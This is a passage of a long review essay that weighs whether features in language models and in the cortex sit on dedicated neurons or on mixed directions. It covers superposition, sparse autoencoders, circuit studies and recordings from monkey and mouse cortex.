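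The energy theories are less informative about language models, where many features have to fit into a limited number of neurons. Their main theorems require a network to reconstruct every variable with a linear readout, which takes at least as many neurons as variables. The theorems therefore explain why features line up with neurons when there are enough neurons, but they don't cover networks with more features than neurons.

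Saving energy is also little reason to separate features that never occur together. Suppose that features s₁ and s₂ are zero when absent and positive when present. A neuron that responds with s₁ + s₂ uses the same energy as two dedicated neurons, plus twice the average of the product s₁s₂. If lipstick and wild boars never appear in the same picture, that product is always zero and a shared neuron uses no extra energy. So when neurons are scarce, a network can combine unrelated features like these with little extra energy, which produces the kind of polysemantic neuron that interpretability researchers find.

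Language models also only partly meet the theories' conditions. Developers commonly penalise large weights during training, but they don't usually penalise activity, and many current models use activation functions that allow negative values.

### Adding neurons until every feature can have one

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested what happens when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Their main task used 512 features, each present in one input out of 64, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover all 512 values using one layer of ReLU neurons. They varied the width of this layer from 16 neurons to more than 512. To measure monosemanticity, they presented each feature separately and counted a neuron as monosemantic if more than 99.9%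 of its total response came from a single feature.

Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons. The share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked in the layer with 512 neurons, one per feature, although Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised the share in the widest networks. The loss fell as the layer grew to 512 neurons and changed little after that.

They also tested whether dedicated neurons raise the loss at a given width. Starting each neuron with a strongly negative constant, so that it ignores weak inputs, produced many more monosemantic neurons than the usual starting point. In layers of 16 to 128 neurons, the losses were indistinguishable. The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse in layers of 256 to 512 neurons and better in wider layers. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemantic neurons compensate for having too few neurons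 for the task.

Even with 1,024 neurons for 512 features, and the usual starting point, whether features got dedicated neurons depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the highest rate, 503 of the features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. At lower rates, far fewer neurons were monosemantic, but the loss was the same. So in this task you can't tell from a network's loss whether its neurons are dedicated, and the way it was trained can matter as much as its width. In the absolute-value task, by contrast, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses.

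Even the most monosemantic networks in the main task kept about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, which together raised every output slightly in proportion to its input. The number of these neurons grew with the size of the compressed input, from 33 for 32 numbers to 130 for 128. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained when an average input contained about 128 features, twice as many as the 64 numbers that carried them.

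Wider layers need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers performed better with the same computation. Elhage and colleagues expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models because these models skip most of their neurons on any given input, so extra neurons add less computation.

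### If features always outnumber neurons

The toy networks became mostly monosemantic because they had only 512 features to learn. Real text may contain far more features than any network has neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models learn about people whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). If there are always more such features to learn, a wider layer may represent more of them and still not have enough neurons to give each feature its own. When all features in the toy model were equally important and equally rare, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, and the features shared dimensions just as much as before.

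Bowers's reply about unfamiliar faces helps a little here, because a network needs to represent only what it uses. Whittington and colleagues similarly say their theory requires neurons only for concepts that something reads out. But a model that predicts every kind of text may use more concepts than it has neurons.

A stronger reply is that important features can have whole dimensions even if features always outnumber neurons. They only need to be important enough compared with the rest. We can check this with the thresholds that Scherlis and colleagues derived. Suppose that there are endlessly many features, all equally rare, and that importance is proportional to 1/rank, so that the tenth feature is a tenth as important as the first. If M features get whole dimensions, those ranked from M to about M(k − 1)/2 share the remaining dimensions, and the network drops all the others. Adding up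 the capacities gives

M ≈ D × (k − 3) / ((k − 1) × ln((k − 1)/2))

For features present in one input out of a thousand, the number of features with whole dimensions (M) is about 16% of the number of dimensions in the layer (D). A layer with 10,000 dimensions therefore has about 1,600 such features, and a layer with 100,000 has about 16,000.

Other patterns of importance give different results.

| Importance of features by rank | Number with a whole dimension as the layer widens | Share of dimensions |
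|---|---|---|
| All equal | Stays at zero | Zero |
| Proportional to 1/rank | Grows in proportion to width | Constant |
| Falls by a fixed percentage at each rank | Grows by about one for each added dimension | Approaches 100% |

A wider layer doesn't reduce the number of features with whole dimensions in any of these cases. Widening the layer lowers λ, so a feature that was important enough for a whole dimension before still is. The objection therefore weakens claims about the share of dimensions that are dedicated much more than claims about their number.

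The middle row is probably the closest to language, because word frequencies roughly follow a 1/rank law. Jermyn and colleagues repeated their width experiment with feature frequencies that followed a similar law, and the number of monosemantic neurons again grew with width. But the calculation assumes that features don't become rarer as the network grows, and a more capable network may learn much rarer features. If the typical feature appeared in one input in a million instead of one in a thousand, the share in the middle row would fall from 16% to about 8%. The number of features with whole dimensions would still rise if the layer more than doubled in width.

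## The case that directions, not neurons, carry the features

A feature can have its own dimension in a layer's activation space without having its own neuron, so many interpretability researchers look for features in directions, which are fixed patterns of activity across several neurons. If they are right, a layer's features could be completely separate even if no neuron were dedicated to any one of them, and we could learn little about a capable network by counting its dedicated neurons.

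### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, A and B, and represents two features of a text, "French" and "medical". Each feature has a value of 1 when present and 0 when absent. In the simplest arrangement, A equals the French value and B equals the medical value. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees, so that

A = 0.71 × (French − medical)

B = 0.71 × (French + medical)

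| Text | A and B before the turn | A and B after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| French only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Medical only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| French and medical | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both neurons now respond to both features, so the share of dedicated neurons has fallen from 100% to zero. The features still don't interfere, because a readout of 0.71A + 0.71B gives 1 for the two French texts and 0 for the others, and 0.71B − 0.71A does the same for medical texts.

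The rotation leaves the distances between responses unchanged, as with the noisy codes of Johnston and colleagues. It also preserves the set of rules that a linear readout can implement, so a rotated population of colour, shape and "red circle" neurons would still support all 16 rules. A cortical area full of mixed neurons might have clean features on perpendicular directions, and so might a language model with few dedicated neurons.

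### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

In the definition that Shi and colleagues use, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each of them back to within a chosen tolerance. They score the decoder on each feature with

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the feature)

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average.

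How well we can recover features that share a dimension depends on which decoders we allow. When two features lie in opposite directions along one dimension, the best linear decoder has an R² of only ½. A ReLU decoder does better as the features become rarer. By the loss formula for the earlier two-feature example, its R² is about 0.95 if each feature appears in 10% of inputs and 0.995 if each appears in 1%.

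Superposition always produces polysemantic neurons. To calculate the overlap between two features' directions, we multiply their weights on each neuron and add up the products. If the total isn't zero, at least one neuron has a nonzero product, so it responds to both features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. After the 45-degree turn, the products for French and medical are −½ on neuron A and +½ on neuron B, so both neurons are polysemantic even though the overlap is zero.

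Superposition need not make every neuron polysemantic. A layer could dedicate neuron A to French and store "medical" and "legal" in opposite directions on neuron B. Computation can also make neurons polysemantic. A network can multiply x and y by computing (x + y)² and (x − y)² in separate neurons, since the difference between the two squares is 4xy. Each neuron then responds to both quantities, even though there are enough neurons for each quantity to have its own.

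Superposition can hide information from the linear readout that neuroscientists use as their test. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to recover every combination of features, the representation needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of features present at once. For a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation, the required width is roughly proportional to the number itself, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 100 of a million features present, and ignoring constant factors, the linear map needs about 10,000 dimensions and the sparse decoder about 900.

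### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Random starting weights may favour the same neuron for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens the overlap. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity and finds that both regularisation (training penalties that favour simpler solutions) and noise in the neurons can cause it.

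We can estimate how often features share a neuron by chance. If training assigns each of n features to whichever of m neurons happened to be most sensitive to it at the start, any two features share a neuron with probability 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs, so we should expect about n²/(2m) collisions. When both features raise the neuron's activity, the resulting errors push them onto different neurons. When one raises it and the other lowers it, ReLU outputs can distinguish them, so the sharing can persist. About half the collisions are of this second kind, which gives roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

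For 256 features, the estimate is 64 polysemantic neurons with 256 neurons in total and four with 4,096. Getting below one would take more than 16,000 neurons. The estimate assumes that unrelated features hardly ever occur together, since otherwise the errors from sharing a neuron would separate them.

A polysemantic neuron isn't proof that a network has too few neurons for its features. This fits the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, in which the learning rate determined how many features got their own neurons, even when there were two neurons per feature. But incidental polysemanticity doesn't support the view that clean features lie on rotated axes, because two features that share a neuron in this way lie along the same line, and no rotation will separate them.

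### What sparse autoencoders recover

To find directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers commonly train a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites a layer's activity x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x′ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ is its activation, which a ReLU keeps from going negative. Training minimises

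‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that most of the fᵢ are zero on any given input. Many researchers call these learned units latents to avoid confusing them with the network's own features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, using the vector that passes between the model's blocks at its midpoint. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Many latents in the larger autoencoders were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

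| Latents | Dead | Remaining latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Some of the latents tracked abstract properties. One became active at a misspelled variable name in Python, at similar bugs in C and Scheme, and at division by zero and other coding errors, but not at typos in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

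They also checked whether the latents duplicated neurons. For a random sample of latents from the smallest autoencoder, they searched all the earlier layers for the most closely correlated neuron. For 82% of the latents, the best correlation was 0.3 or lower.

A low correlation alone doesn't rule out a dedicated neuron. If an autoencoder split one neuron's rare feature evenly among ten latents, each latent would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with the neuron. But Templeton and colleagues also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of latents and found almost no resemblance in meaning. They then had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activity. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average.

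Sparse autoencoders may also uncover features that two networks share. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard similarity measures can give very low scores to networks with identical features. If two networks store the same n features in m neurons along independent random directions, the expected similarity is about m/(m + n). With 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, it is 0.09 on a scale where 1 means identical geometry. In pretrained vision and language models, similarity was higher between autoencoder latents than between raw activations. The directions in real networks may not be independent, so the formula probably overstates the problem for models with similar architectures and training.

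### Whether the latents are the network's features

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of latents is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the latents capture the model's computations. More recent critics point out that the latents can be polysemantic too, which is a more serious problem for the idea that autoencoders replace messy neurons with clean features.

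*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces this to features that often occur together. The penalty on activity gives a reason to combine them. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both have a value of 1. Representing them with separate latents adds 2 to the sum of activities, while a single latent pointing halfway between them adds only √2, or about 1.41. If the pair is common enough, a latent for the combination is worth having, much as a "red circle" neuron might be.

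The analysis depends on how often features occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Two independent features that each appear in half of all inputs are uncorrelated but occur together in a quarter of inputs. The analysis covers two known faults in autoencoders: splitting, in which several latents divide up one feature, and hedging, in which a latent blends in part of another feature. Earlier researchers associated splitting with autoencoders that have very many latents, but both faults can also appear in those with few.

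Good scores for interpretability may not be strong evidence either. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues kept autoencoders' directions close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability between training runs among the known problems. If two runs on the same layer give different latents, the choice of latents is partly arbitrary, as the choice of axes was in the rotation example.

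These criticisms mean that we can't take a list of latents as the true features and judge neurons against it, but they don't support the idea that each feature has its own neuron. A latent that responds to a mixture may still be more selective than the neurons, and the steering experiments show that some latents influence the model's behaviour in the expected way.

### Looking for directions in the visual cortex

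In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for interpretable directions in both kinds of network. They grouped images that produced similar patterns of activity and took the centre of each group as a direction. They then compared these directions with single neurons by taking the five images that activated each most strongly and measuring how similar those images were to one another.

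An automated version of this test agreed moderately well with human judgements for the early layers of an image classifier, scoring up to 0.71, where chance is 0.5. Klindt and colleagues therefore concentrated on an early layer with 256 neurons. Directions in that layer were more interpretable than neurons, whether the researchers looked for 128, 256 or 512 directions.

Klindt and colleagues found the same pattern in two sets of recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. In the first, which covered 449 recording sites and 1,379 images, they found directions for faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters. The second covered 159 neurons in a face area and 2,100 pictures of faces. Higgins and colleagues had used it in 2021 to argue that single neurons encode separate, interpretable properties of faces, but Klindt and colleagues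 found that their directions matched such properties better than the neurons did. Directions also did better than single measurement points in brain scans of people viewing natural images, although each point already combines many neurons.

Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition. Their results are also consistent with features that don't overlap but are rotated relative to the neurons, since either arrangement would make some directions more interpretable than the neurons. The comparison also favours directions, because they are chosen using the activity while the neurons are fixed in advance. When Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained image networks, directions were again more interpretable than neurons. Part of the advantage therefore probably comes from the images and the method. The same check can't be run on the brain, because there are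 no untrained adult brains to compare.

Their results also give some support to the view that individual neurons carry features. They added together the activity of every pair of neurons in a layer, and most pairs were less interpretable than the better of the two neurons alone. Pairing improved interpretability least for the neurons that were already interpretable. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, it would be surprising to find many neurons that are interpretable without being combined with others.

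### Why the neuron axes still matter

A rotation is no longer harmless once a nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately. Suppose the layer in the rotation example applies a ReLU to A and B, and the features can now take values above 1. A text with a value of 3 for both French and medical gives A = 0 and B = 4.24. A text with a medical value of 6 and no French gives A = −4.24 and B = 4.24, and the ReLU turns the negative value into zero. The two texts now produce identical responses, so no later layer can tell them apart. A third neuron that responds to "medical minus French" would restore the missing information, but the layer would then use three neurons for two features, when two dedicated neurons would be enough.

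If this pressure matters, networks trained separately should tend to learn similar axes. The usual measures of similarity can't detect this because they ignore rotations. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces one that can. It matches neurons in one network with neurons in the other that respond similarly, splitting the matches when the networks differ in size, and averages the correlations. For two copies of our two-neuron layer, with uncorrelated features of equal variance, the average is 1. If we rotate one copy by 45 degrees, the average falls to 0.71, while a measure that ignores rotations stays at 1. Khosla and Williams found that individual units' responses matched better than chance in deep layers of artificial networks and in brains.

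*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended this to several brain systems and to image and sound networks with different architectures and training objectives. The axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The paper also reports that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later areas than the alternatives.

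Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the axes affect performance. They trained 180 image classifiers while pushing one layer towards or away from the corresponding layer of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. But their measure of similarity reflects the geometry of the whole population as well as the axes. A network pushed away from a good reference may have lost a useful geometry, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. Axes that are consistent across networks also needn't each represent a single feature, since two networks could share the same polysemantic neurons.

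In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study led by the research organisation Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" after "The parent" and "are" after "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice, using 300 pairs of sentences per task, and tested the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs. They fixed every other unit at its average activity to see whether the circuit was sufficient and, in a separate test, fixed the circuit's own units to see whether the preference disappeared.

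About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. With the best ranking method tested, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder latents. Results were similar for the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers used the output of the feed-forward layer as their baseline. That output is the neurons' activity multiplied by a matrix, and no activation function acts on its coordinates individually. Circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons. This is close to a direct test of the rotation argument, because the same layer's contribution looks much sparser along the neurons' axes, which the architecture favours, than along the output's axes, which it doesn't.

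Single neurons could also control behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found one neuron whose automatically generated description concerned the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing this neuron's activity alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

A small circuit doesn't require dedicated neurons, though. The 200 neurons for verb agreement may have other functions in other texts, and the tests covered only four simple sentence patterns. In the Dallas example, the automatic search returned 257 neurons and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, so most of the circuit was harder to interpret than the neurons they highlighted.

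Neurons can matter without being dedicated to single features if each feature uses a small, fixed set of them. Elhage and colleagues found this in a toy network with ten features and five ReLU neurons. When the features were very rare, each one used a different pair of neurons, filling all ten possible pairs. Every neuron took part in four features, so none was dedicated. A randomly rotated version of this layer would also have no dedicated neurons, but only in the original could a researcher identify each feature by checking two neurons.

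## What recordings from the cortex show

The case for mixing rests on the claim that the brain's most flexible areas are full of neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity. To support this claim, recordings would have to show that these neurons are common and that they add dimensions to the population's activity that specialised neurons can't supply.

### A memory task with 24 conditions

The best-known evidence is the monkey recordings from 2013 that Fusi discussed with MIT News. Two monkeys had learned to remember a pair of objects in order. One object appeared on a screen, a different one appeared after a pause, and a test followed after a second pause. In recognition blocks, the monkey watched further sequences and released a bar when one matched. In recall blocks, three objects appeared together and the monkey had to look at the two it had seen, in the right order. Two kinds of test, four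 possible first objects and three remaining second objects gave 24 conditions.

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed the activity of 237 neurons in the monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex during the part of each trial before the test. Most were selective for at least one of the three variables at some point, and a large proportion had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded when object C came first, more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mainly when object A or D came second, but only in recall blocks and only after object C.

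Experimenters usually call a neuron selective for a variable if its average response differs between the variable's values, but comparing averages can miss information. The neuron for red circles and blue squares in the earlier table has an average response of ½ to red pictures and ½ to blue ones, so by this test it isn't selective for colour. Together with the shape neuron, though, it identifies the colour of every picture.

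Rigotti and colleagues checked whether the prefrontal population contained information of this kind. They added noise to each neuron's responses to make its average the same for both kinds of test while preserving the differences between individual conditions. A decoder using the whole population could still predict which test was coming. Its accuracy rose during the trial, as the monkey had more to remember, and approached the accuracy for the unaltered data. The decoder could also identify the two objects after the same treatment.

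### Counting the classifications a readout can learn

Noise makes dimensionality hard to measure directly, because it scatters the responses in every direction. Rigotti and colleagues instead estimated how many classifications a linear readout could learn. A classification is a rule like those for the four pictures, so 24 conditions allow 2²⁴ of them, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained readouts on some of the trials and tested them on the rest. From the estimated number N of learnable classifications they calculated the dimensionality as

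d = log₂ N

This count includes the offset, so the maximum is 24. The formula is exact at that maximum and approximate below it.

As the researchers added neurons, the estimated dimensionality of the recorded population rose to 24, the maximum. A simulated population of pure neurons with the same level of noise stayed below 8, because pure neurons can supply only one dimension for the kind of test, three for each object and one for the offset. During the first pause, when the monkey had seen only one object and there were eight conditions, the recorded neurons again reached the maximum, but their advantage over pure neurons was much smaller. This fits the earlier calculation that pure neurons lose a larger share of the rules as tasks grow.

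Rigotti and colleagues found that the extra dimensions came mostly from broad, irregular mixtures like those in the 2010 model with random connections. A population of 24 conjunction neurons, one for each condition, would also have 24 dimensions, and each neuron would be easy to interpret. The researchers ruled out this alternative for their data because a typical condition activated many of the neurons, and the most selective responses contributed little to the dimensionality.

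Dimensionality can't exceed the number of conditions, so 24 was the highest value this experiment could have found. A monkey encounters far more than 24 situations in its life, and we can't tell from this result how many of them the same neurons could distinguish.

The estimate also relied on artificial neurons, which Rigotti and colleagues added to the 237 recorded ones by relabelling the objects, so that a real neuron's responses to A, B, C and D became an artificial neuron's responses to B, D, A and C. This is reasonable if the cortex treats the objects alike and every type of response exists for every object. The researchers checked that relabelling did not itself add dimensions. They also combined neurons from different sessions as if they had been recorded at the same time. This discards any correlations between neurons, although these seemed to have little effect on decoding.

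### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

If the extra dimensions help the monkey, there should be fewer of them when it makes a mistake. Only the recall task produced enough mistakes to analyse, and 121 neurons had enough error trials. The dimensionality of their activity was close to the maximum of 12, the number of task conditions, on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. But a decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they saw.

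Rigotti and colleagues then split each neuron's response into a linear and a nonlinear part. The gap between correct and error trials remained when they removed the linear part, but almost vanished when they removed the nonlinear part. This fits the readout argument, in which rules that combine variables depend on the nonlinear part.

The link with errors is only a correlation. The researchers ruled out differences in the number of trials, in average firing rates and in the variability of single neurons, but they didn't alter the nonlinear responses to see whether mistakes followed. They also argue that nonlinear mixed neurons are more sensitive than pure ones to signals unrelated to the task. If so, a lapse of attention might disturb these neurons first but cause the mistake in some other way.

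A later study of single neurons didn't find the same link. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Dang et al., 2022) compared monkeys' prefrontal and parietal neurons during a working-memory task. Neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity were more common in the prefrontal areas, and mixing there became stronger within a session as the monkeys learned that session's patterns. But mixing did not differ appreciably between correct and error trials in either region. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a population's dimensionality can change even when the average neuron barely does. Still, the evidence that mixing is common in prefrontal cortex is much stronger than the evidence that behaviour depends on it.

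Mixing is not confined to prefrontal cortex either, as the parietal recordings that Johnston and colleagues analysed showed.

### Fourteen thousand neurons in the mouse cortex

Studies of one or two areas can't show how common mixing is across the cortex. Posani, Wang and colleagues released the largest survey in 2024 as *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* and published it in *Nature* in 2026. It covers more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026).

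The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that makes its data public. In each trial, an image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. The image appeared on one side 80% of the time in one block of trials and 20% in the next, so the mouse could learn which side to expect.

For each neuron, Posani and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted its activity from eight variables: the current block, the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. The regression gave each neuron eight numbers, which locate it in an eight-dimensional space. A region's neurons should form separate clumps in this space if they belong to specialised groups, and one diffuse cloud if they mix variables freely.

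A clustering algorithm will divide any cloud of data points into groups, even if the groups aren't real. So Posani and colleagues measured how well separated the groups were by comparing each neuron's distance from the others in its group with its distance from the nearest neurons outside it. They then generated artificial neurons from a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with the same averages and the same correlations between variables, and clustered them the same way. A region counted as having specialised groups only if its real neurons were better separated than the artificial ones. In one prefrontal region, the algorithm produced plausible groups for whisker movement and for a combination of side and choice, but they were no more distinct than groups in the artificial data.

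In the 2024 version, only three regions passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that handles touch from the forelimbs. The test required at least 50 neurons that the regression described adequately, and only about 20 of the 43 regions had that many. Among those 20 or so, groups were generally less distinct in regions nearer the cognitive end of the cortex than in those nearer the sensory end (correlation −0.63).

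Specialisation reappeared on a larger scale. When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from several regions that had failed the test, they found distinct groups in the somatomotor and medial parts of the cortex and in the cortex as a whole, but not in the prefrontal part. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to a map of voters, where whole districts lean one way but each contains a mixture of opinions.

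### Specialised groups and dedicated neurons

A region can fail this test and still have some dedicated neurons. Suppose one neuron in twenty responds to a single variable while the rest are spread over every possible mixture. The dedicated neurons would lie within or at the edges of the cloud without forming a clump, so the region would fail. Fusi, who co-led the study, also allows for specialised neurons in the Zuckerman Institute's account, calling them "the exceptions" and not the rule.

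Passing the test doesn't mean that the neurons are dedicated either. Two groups in the primary visual cortex responded mainly to the block and two to whisker movement. Neurons in a fifth group resembled one another, but each combined the image's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice.

The eight variables also describe only coarsely what a neuron might respond to. On average, the regression explained 16% of the variance in a neuron's activity. None of the variables could reveal a visual neuron tuned to edges at a particular angle, a type of specialized neuron that neuroscientists have long described in this area.

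Older studies had the opposite bias. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports an argument by Paninski, the study's other senior author, that lowering a single electrode into the brain can miss quieter neurons that respond to a range of things. Fusi adds that researchers spent decades discarding neurons whose responses they couldn't understand. If so, early recordings exaggerated the share of specialized neurons, and newer probes, which record from many neurons at once, give a fairer sample.

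The scarcity of specialised groups fits poorly with the theory that neurons specialise to save energy. Posani and colleagues suggest that the saving may be too small to matter compared with the brain's large baseline consumption. The gradient in the cortex is also the reverse of the one in the deeper networks of Whittington and colleagues, where early layers stayed mixed and later layers specialised.

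Posani and colleagues also suggest that the task was too simple to require specialised groups of neurons. The mice were highly trained, often overtrained, on a single task. In simulated recurrent networks, only complex tasks require specialised groups, so an experiment with several demanding tasks might find more such groups. That result would count against the simplest version of the argument for mixing, in which harder demands always produce more mixed neurons.

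### From "always high-dimensional" to "highly separable"

In the mouse study, Posani and colleagues measured dimensionality in two ways and got different results. Both measures used the 16 conditions formed by combining two values of each of four variables: the image's side, its contrast, the block, and the amount of whisker movement.

The first measure depends on how evenly the differences between conditions are spread over the available axes. If λᵢ is the variance along axis i, the participation ratio is

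PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The participation ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one axis and n if it is spread equally over n axes. It was lower in primary sensory regions and rose towards the cognitive ones, with a correlation of 0.75. Regions whose neurons fell into less distinct groups tended to have higher ratios.

The second measure, separability, is closer to the count that Rigotti and colleagues used. Neuroscientists call it "shattering dimensionality", and it is the fraction of equal two-way splits of the conditions that a linear readout can learn. Four conditions in a straight line can be split equally in three ways, but a linear readout can learn only the split that cuts the line in the middle. If the conditions are scattered slightly off the line and noise is low, it can learn all three. Separability is then perfect, even though almost all the variance still lies along one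 axis and the participation ratio is close to 1.

Before measuring separability, Posani and colleagues merged any conditions that a readout couldn't distinguish in a given region. This left as few as 5 conditions in one somatosensory region and all 16 in the secondary motor cortex. They then tested 200 random divisions of the remaining conditions and counted a division as learnable if the readout's accuracy was at least 65% (chance was 50%). In almost every region, about 90% or more of the divisions were learnable.

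Merging the conditions first makes high scores easier to reach. A region that represented only the side of the image would have two conditions left and one way to divide them. It would score 100% but couldn't support a rule about anything else. The result therefore means that regions can separate the conditions they represent, not that every region could support any rule about the task. The flexible regions distinguish more conditions, and the number of conditions distinguished increased along the hierarchy with a correlation of 0.74.

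The title of the *Nature* paper has "highly separable" where the preprint had "always high-dimensional". The new wording describes the results better, because separability was high everywhere but dimensionality was not. Posani and colleagues had already restricted the high-dimensional code to "all but the lower levels" of the hierarchy in a revised summary, but kept "always" in the title. In the abstract of a talk, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, Posani (2026) adds that separability is maximal "when accounting for information that is actually encoded in each area". In all these versions, the main findings are that specialised groups are rare within regions and that separability is high throughout the cortex.

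### Specialists in the frontal cortex

Some studies of flexible areas have found distinct groups of neurons rather than a continuous mix of responses. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats while the rats judged a stimulus and weighed possible rewards. The neurons fell into groups, and each group's responses matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. Neurons that sent output to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, carried a single variable, the overall value of the choice. According to The Transmitter, a 2021 study supports these findings.

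Raposo and colleagues (2014) had reached the opposite conclusion about rats' posterior parietal cortex in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*. The rats made decisions based on sights, sounds or both. If the neurons formed specialised groups, many would have responses unusually similar to those of some other neurons. Raposo and colleagues found no more similarity than they would expect if response properties were distributed at random across the neurons.

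The two studies covered different areas and used different tasks, so both could be correct. The mouse survey can't resolve the disagreement because it tested only one small part of the orbitofrontal cortex for groups, and its task didn't measure confidence.

The choice of variables may also explain part of the disagreement. A rat's confidence depends on how clear the stimulus was and on whether its choice agrees with that stimulus. A neuron that tracks confidence would therefore show nonlinear mixed selectivity if an experimenter described it by stimulus and choice, but pure selectivity if they described it by confidence. Kaufman and colleagues made the same point about neurons that encode the value of an action. So the groups of neurons that Hirokawa and colleagues found are good evidence for dedicated neurons in a flexible area, but not good evidence against nonlinear mixing there.

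A neuron's apparent speciality can also change within seconds. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* describes a 2026 experiment in which Osako, Sur, Buschman and colleagues trained mice to judge whether two tones were the same. One group of prefrontal neurons stored the first tone until the second arrived, then stored the planned action. Parietal neurons seemed to store only the tone. Recordings made only between the two tones would have suggested that the prefrontal neurons were dedicated to tones.

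### Does dimensionality rise or fall towards the frontal cortex?

In *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, Brincat and colleagues (2018) found that dimensionality fell step by step from visual areas to prefrontal cortex. They compared six areas while monkeys sorted stimuli by colour or direction of motion, with a shape cue indicating which to use. Visual areas closely followed the physical stimuli, while prefrontal cortex mainly represented the current rule and the category of the stimulus. The readout argument suggests the opposite pattern, with the highest dimensionality in the areas in charge of flexible behaviour.

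Brain scans of people showed the opposite trend. *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* compared brain responses to 33 images and calculated how many dimensions were needed to reproduce most of the differences between those responses. The number was relatively low in early visual areas and much higher in frontal and parietal networks. But each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons. Noise can also raise this kind of estimate, and it may be worse in areas that respond less strongly to pictures.

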